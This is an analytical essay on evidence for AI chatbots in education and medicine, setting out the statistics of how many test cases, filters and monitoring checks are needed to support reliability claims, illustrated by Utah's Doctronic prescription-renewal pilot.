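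Models newer than GPT-4 make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. This removes one possible cause of harm but makes copying answers more rewarding. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference in learning between versions of ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT-4 reasons better than ChatGPT-3.5. It attributes this to the tasks, which rarely needed the extra ability.

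Newer experiments give conflicting results on whether chatbots help, and much of the work is with university students rather than school pupils. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied a new topic with or without AI. Access to AI raised test scores by 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile, and the gain lasted at least a week. Part of the benefit came from students spending less time writing and more time looking for information. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect.

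These results are compatible if the effect depends on which part of the work the chatbot takes over. An undergraduate who saves time on writing can spend it on the topic, but a pupil who gets the solution to an equation skips the exercise. The effect may also depend on what the student already knows. Lehmann and colleagues found in *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) that language models widened the gap between students with high and low prior knowledge. In the Turkish school, both chatbots narrowed the differences between pupils during practice, but not in the exam.

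Hints that a model writes in advance may be a safer use. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to receive hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help with algebra and statistics. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help. Learning gains did not differ significantly between the two hint groups, but the study was too small to establish that the hints were equally effective. In the British trial where tutors approved every message, pupils also did well on the next topic, though they never used the model unsupervised.

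A developer could turn the Turkish team's instruction into a firmer rule. One of the practice problems asked for the equation of a line through a given point, and the answer was $2x-3y+13=0$. Software could block any reply that contained this equation or an equivalent one, such as $y=\tfrac{2}{3}x+\tfrac{13}{3}$. But a chatbot could still lead the pupil through every step, leaving her only to write down the last line. To find out whether she had learned the method, her teacher would have to give her a problem about another line to solve without the laptop.

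## How much testing a reliability claim needs

A chatbot can pass a few tests by luck. A hospital needs to run far more than a few, because the errors it most wants to avoid are rare. A chatbot that misses 1 in 1,000 emergencies has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 test emergencies without missing any.

### The arithmetic of a clean test

Say the hospital wants to claim that its chatbot misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 emergencies. Write $p$ for that limit and $n$ for the number of test cases, and assume the cases are independent, so that a miss on one has no bearing on the next. A chatbot that misses emergencies at exactly the rate $p$ gets all $n$ right with probability $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, the hospital needs this probability to be at most 5%:

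$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$. For 1 in 10,000, the exact answer is 29,956 cases.

One miss doesn't sink the claim, but the hospital then needs a larger test. It has to make the chance of one miss or none at most 5%, so it solves

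$$(1-p)^n+np(1-p)^{n-1}\le 0.05$$

and gets about 47,400 cases. The same calculation gives the other figures here:

| Claimed limit | Cases needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

Before testing starts, the hospital has to choose how many misses it will allow. If it plans for no misses but extends the test to 47,400 cases after seeing one, a chatbot exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. A strict plan also rejects many good chatbots. One that misses 1 in 20,000 emergencies, half the permitted rate, would pass the no-miss test only 22% of the time.

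Finding the cases may be harder than grading them. If 2% of conversations are emergencies, the hospital needs about 1.5 million real conversations to collect 29,956 emergencies. At 10,000 conversations a week, that takes almost three years. Two clinicians who each spent five minutes on every emergency would need a combined total of about 5,000 hours. Testers can avoid the wait by writing the emergencies themselves, but they would then be testing the chatbot on their own wording instead of parents'.

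### What each test case is worth

The formula counts independent cases, and a large test may contain few of them. Testers might produce 30,000 cases by rewording 1,000 scenarios 30 times each. If the chatbot's success depended only on the scenario, the rewording would add nothing, and a clean result would support a limit of about 1 in 330. Usually the truth lies in between. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of cases as

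$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of versions of each scenario and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With $m=30$ and a correlation of only 0.1, the 30,000 cases are worth about 7,700, enough for a limit of roughly 1 in 2,600. (For very rare failures this is a rough guide.) In the January test of ChatGPT Health, most of the missed emergencies came from asthma cases, so the correlation can be high. A school has the same problem if it tests a tutor on the work of 30 pupils who all learned one wrong method from the same teacher.

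Test questions can also be easier than real ones. Suppose 90% of parents describe an emergency clearly, and the chatbot misses 1 in 100,000 of those emergencies. The other 10% write something like "a bit floppy and not herself", and the chatbot misses 1 in 100. A test of 30,000 clear descriptions would probably find no misses, but the chatbot would miss about 1 in 1,000 emergencies overall, ten times the claimed limit. Testing more clear descriptions would make the hospital more confident in a false claim.

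Graders who overlook errors make the chatbot look more reliable than it is. If they catch a random 80% of misses, the hospital needs about 37,400 cases instead of 29,956, which is feasible. But if they never recognise one particular kind of miss, because they mistakenly think the chatbot's answer is correct, testing more cases won't reveal it.

### When the model changes after the test

Even a perfect test is evidence about only one version of a system, and developers replace versions quickly. Performance doesn't change evenly from one version to the next. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.5 on clinicians' cases but no better on the criteria with the strongest backing from physicians. A change can also fix one fault and cause another. Training GPT-4o-mini to reject senseless requests about drugs made it refuse some reasonable ones.

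A hospital therefore can't assume that a better average means fewer missed emergencies. It can rerun its old cases on the new version, which takes little computing, and software could filter out the answers whose advice hasn't changed. If 5% had changed, clinicians would read about 1,500 answers instead of 30,000. This works only if the software can distinguish "one spoonful" from "two spoonfuls". The hospital also needs some new cases each time, because a developer who adjusts a prompt until the old cases pass learns little about how the chatbot handles other cases.

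### The argument from aircraft software

Aircraft engineers faced a much harder version of this problem when computers took over flight controls. The usual target for a flight-critical component was a failure probability of at most one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Under the formula, engineers would need three billion flights without a failure to show this, which would take about 3.4 million years on a single test rig.

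In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing can't establish reliability at this level. They also rejected a popular shortcut, the reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers fix each fault. They found that this approach still requires excessive testing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". He and Lorenzo Strigini had argued in 1993 that testing alone can't show ultra-high reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related software, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level while acknowledging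 that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

A failure limit of 1 in 10,000 is far from ultra-high reliability. A big hospital group or a developer could pay to have 30,000 emergencies graded, so the argument doesn't make that claim untestable. The argument is stronger for a limit of 1 in a million. At the same ten minutes of clinicians' time per case, three million emergencies would take about 500,000 hours, or roughly 280 years of full-time work for one person.

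### Evidence from outside the test

One reply is that a hospital rarely starts from complete ignorance. It may have records from an earlier version or results from another hospital. In Bayesian statistics, which combines prior belief with new data, it can treat that evidence as equivalent to $b$ cases already seen without a failure. The requirement becomes

$$(1-p)^{b+n}\le 0.05$$

With $b=20{,}000$, the hospital needs only 9,956 new cases. But that choice means being 86% sure, before the test, that the chatbot misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 emergencies. Careful experts could disagree widely about whether the earlier evidence justifies that much confidence, especially if it came from another version of the chatbot.

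A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. For the fever chatbot, an engineer could show from the code that the chatbot always asks about danger signs before the model writes anything. Clinicians could show from hospital records how many emergencies those questions would catch. Tests would then have to cover only the remaining claims.

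This can greatly reduce the testing. If the fixed questions reliably caught 90% of emergencies, the model could miss 1 in 1,000 of the others and the whole system would still miss only 1 in 10,000 emergencies. Testing the model on 2,995 emergencies that the questions don't catch, with no misses, would be enough. Those emergencies would make up only 0.2% of conversations, so collecting them from real use would still take about 1.5 million conversations. The safety case therefore saves clinicians' time but doesn't shorten the wait for cases, unless testers write the hard cases themselves.

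A safety case can also be wrong in ways that its readers don't notice. If nobody thought of a danger sign, neither the test questions nor the argument will include it. People can also easily multiply the success rates of several safeguards without checking that the safeguards fail independently.

### Two filters that miss the same things

A developer might put two filters after the model, each of which misses 5% of dangerous answers. If the filters fail independently, $0.05\times0.05=0.25\%$ of dangerous answers get past both. If they fail on exactly the same answers, 5% get past both, and the second filter is useless.

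Separate programming doesn't ensure independence, because some dangerous answers are harder to spot for everybody. Suppose 10% of them are subtle, and each filter misses 41% of the subtle ones and 1% of the obvious ones. Each then misses 5% overall. Even if the filters are independent within each kind, together they miss

$$0.1\times0.41^2+0.9\times0.01^2\approx1.7\%$$

which is almost seven times the figure from simple multiplication.

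Aircraft designers had hoped to reach very low failure rates by having separate teams write several versions of a program. Butler and Finelli objected that, at such low rates, experiments can't confirm that the versions fail independently. In a companion paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they added that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

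A hospital is better placed, because it can plant dangerous answers and count how many get past both filters. If one filter catches all of 59 planted answers, that is enough to show that it misses less than 5%. Showing that the two filters together miss less than 0.25% takes 1,197 planted answers, again with no misses. A vendor who ran the 59-answer test on each filter and multiplied the two 5% limits would be claiming 0.25% with only enough evidence to claim 5%.

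### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing a medical AI system in stages that resemble these calculations. Since January 2026, software from Doctronic has handled prescription renewal requests. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The software checks for a more recent prescription, asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and new illnesses, and either approves a renewal of 30 to 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

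Doctronic's main evidence before the pilot was its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. But renewing a long-term prescription is a different task. The American College of Physicians (ACP) points out that a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

Under the agreement, physicians review every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes out, and every decision for the next 1,000 patients after it goes out. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) described the first stage differently, as the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class.

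No errors in 250 cases would put an upper limit of about 1.2% on the error rate. The original list has nine classes, so the version in the press would require 2,250 reviews, 250 per class, and would give that limit for each class. The agreement's version would give it only for the average over 192 drugs, from vitamin C to apixaban, which prevents blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. Five of the 192 drugs act against clotting. If patients were spread evenly over the list, six or seven of the 250 would be taking one of those five, and no errors among seven patients is compatible with an error rate as high as 35%.

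In May, the state published results from the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing physicians, who worked with Doctronic, agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. Either the first or the second physician supported renewal in 97% of cases.

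The 97% figure is biased upward because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first objected. The second physician could therefore reverse an objection to a renewal but not an approval. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small and doesn't give the number of cases. If there were 200, about 144 would have been recommended renewals, and neither physician would have supported about 4 of those. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of unsupported renewals would run from under 1% to 7%.

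Most of those disagreements were probably not dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, updated about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents and rates the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. The pilot's error rate therefore depends heavily on whether errors include all unsupported renewals or only harmful ones. The agreement names concordance with physicians as a benchmark for the first stage but sets no minimum, so the state must decide afterwards what was good enough.

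TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* adds that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If the software didn't ask about a recent fall, a physician reviewing a renewal for a clot-prevention drug might never learn of it. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to patients' existing records. The state's later slides list better record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

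The software may also change between stages. Physicians thought that 31% of its referrals to them were overcautious, and a founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. If the software also approved those cases alone, about one in nine of its approvals would be of a kind it used to leave to a physician. Reviews of its earlier approvals would be weak evidence about these new ones. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy, warned in JAMA Health Forum that vendors may significantly change an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first got, TechTarget reports.

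In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good reason to continue the first stage, but it doesn't justify the later ones. For those, the reviews planned for the next 1,000 patients matter most. If reviews of all 1,250 patients in the first two stages found no errors, the limit on the error rate would fall to 0.24%. But Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it would check only 10% of cases in the second stage. That would bring the total to 350 reviewed patients and, if there were no errors, the limit to about 0.85%.

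The state has since started an independent evaluation, and *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports a wider programme. One of the new pilots prescribes acne creams and gels. *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (HealthDay, 2026) says physicians will review its first 100 patients in advance and the next 400 afterwards. If they found no errors in the first 100, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, which seems tolerable when the likely harm is dry skin but would be a poor standard for apixaban.

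### What monitoring finds, and when

FDA's idea of accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring works only if the monitoring detects harm soon enough. Spot checks are slow. If reviewers read a random share $s$ of cases, their chance of missing all of $N$ errors is $(1-s)^N$. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, $N$ has to reach 29 when they read 10% of cases and 59 when they read 5%. These numbers are the same for rare and common errors, but rare errors take longer to accumulate. In a service with 1,000 renewals a month and one serious error in 1,000, reviewers reading 10% would need 29 months to reach that 95% chance, while Utah's agreement lasts 12 months.

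Complaints and reports from pharmacists can reveal an obvious error much sooner, but they work less well for harm that looks like ordinary illness. If 1% of patients on these drugs went into hospital in a given month anyway, and careless renewals raised this to 1.1%, a comparison would need about 163,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Kenyan trial, with fewer than 10,000 patients, was too small for the same reason.

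Large changes are easier to catch. Before each update, a hospital can run 300 known emergencies through the new version, which would almost certainly reveal a fault that affects one in 50 emergencies. It can also track how often the emergency message appears. If the message normally appeared in 2% of 10,000 weekly conversations and an update halved that rate, the count would drop from about 200 to 100 in the first week.

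A smaller fault could pass both checks. Suppose an update raises the rate of missed emergencies from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the chatbot handles 200 emergencies a week, its developer would need 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, even if every chat were linked to later hospital admissions. By then, the chatbot would have missed three emergencies on average, and the developer might already have released another version.
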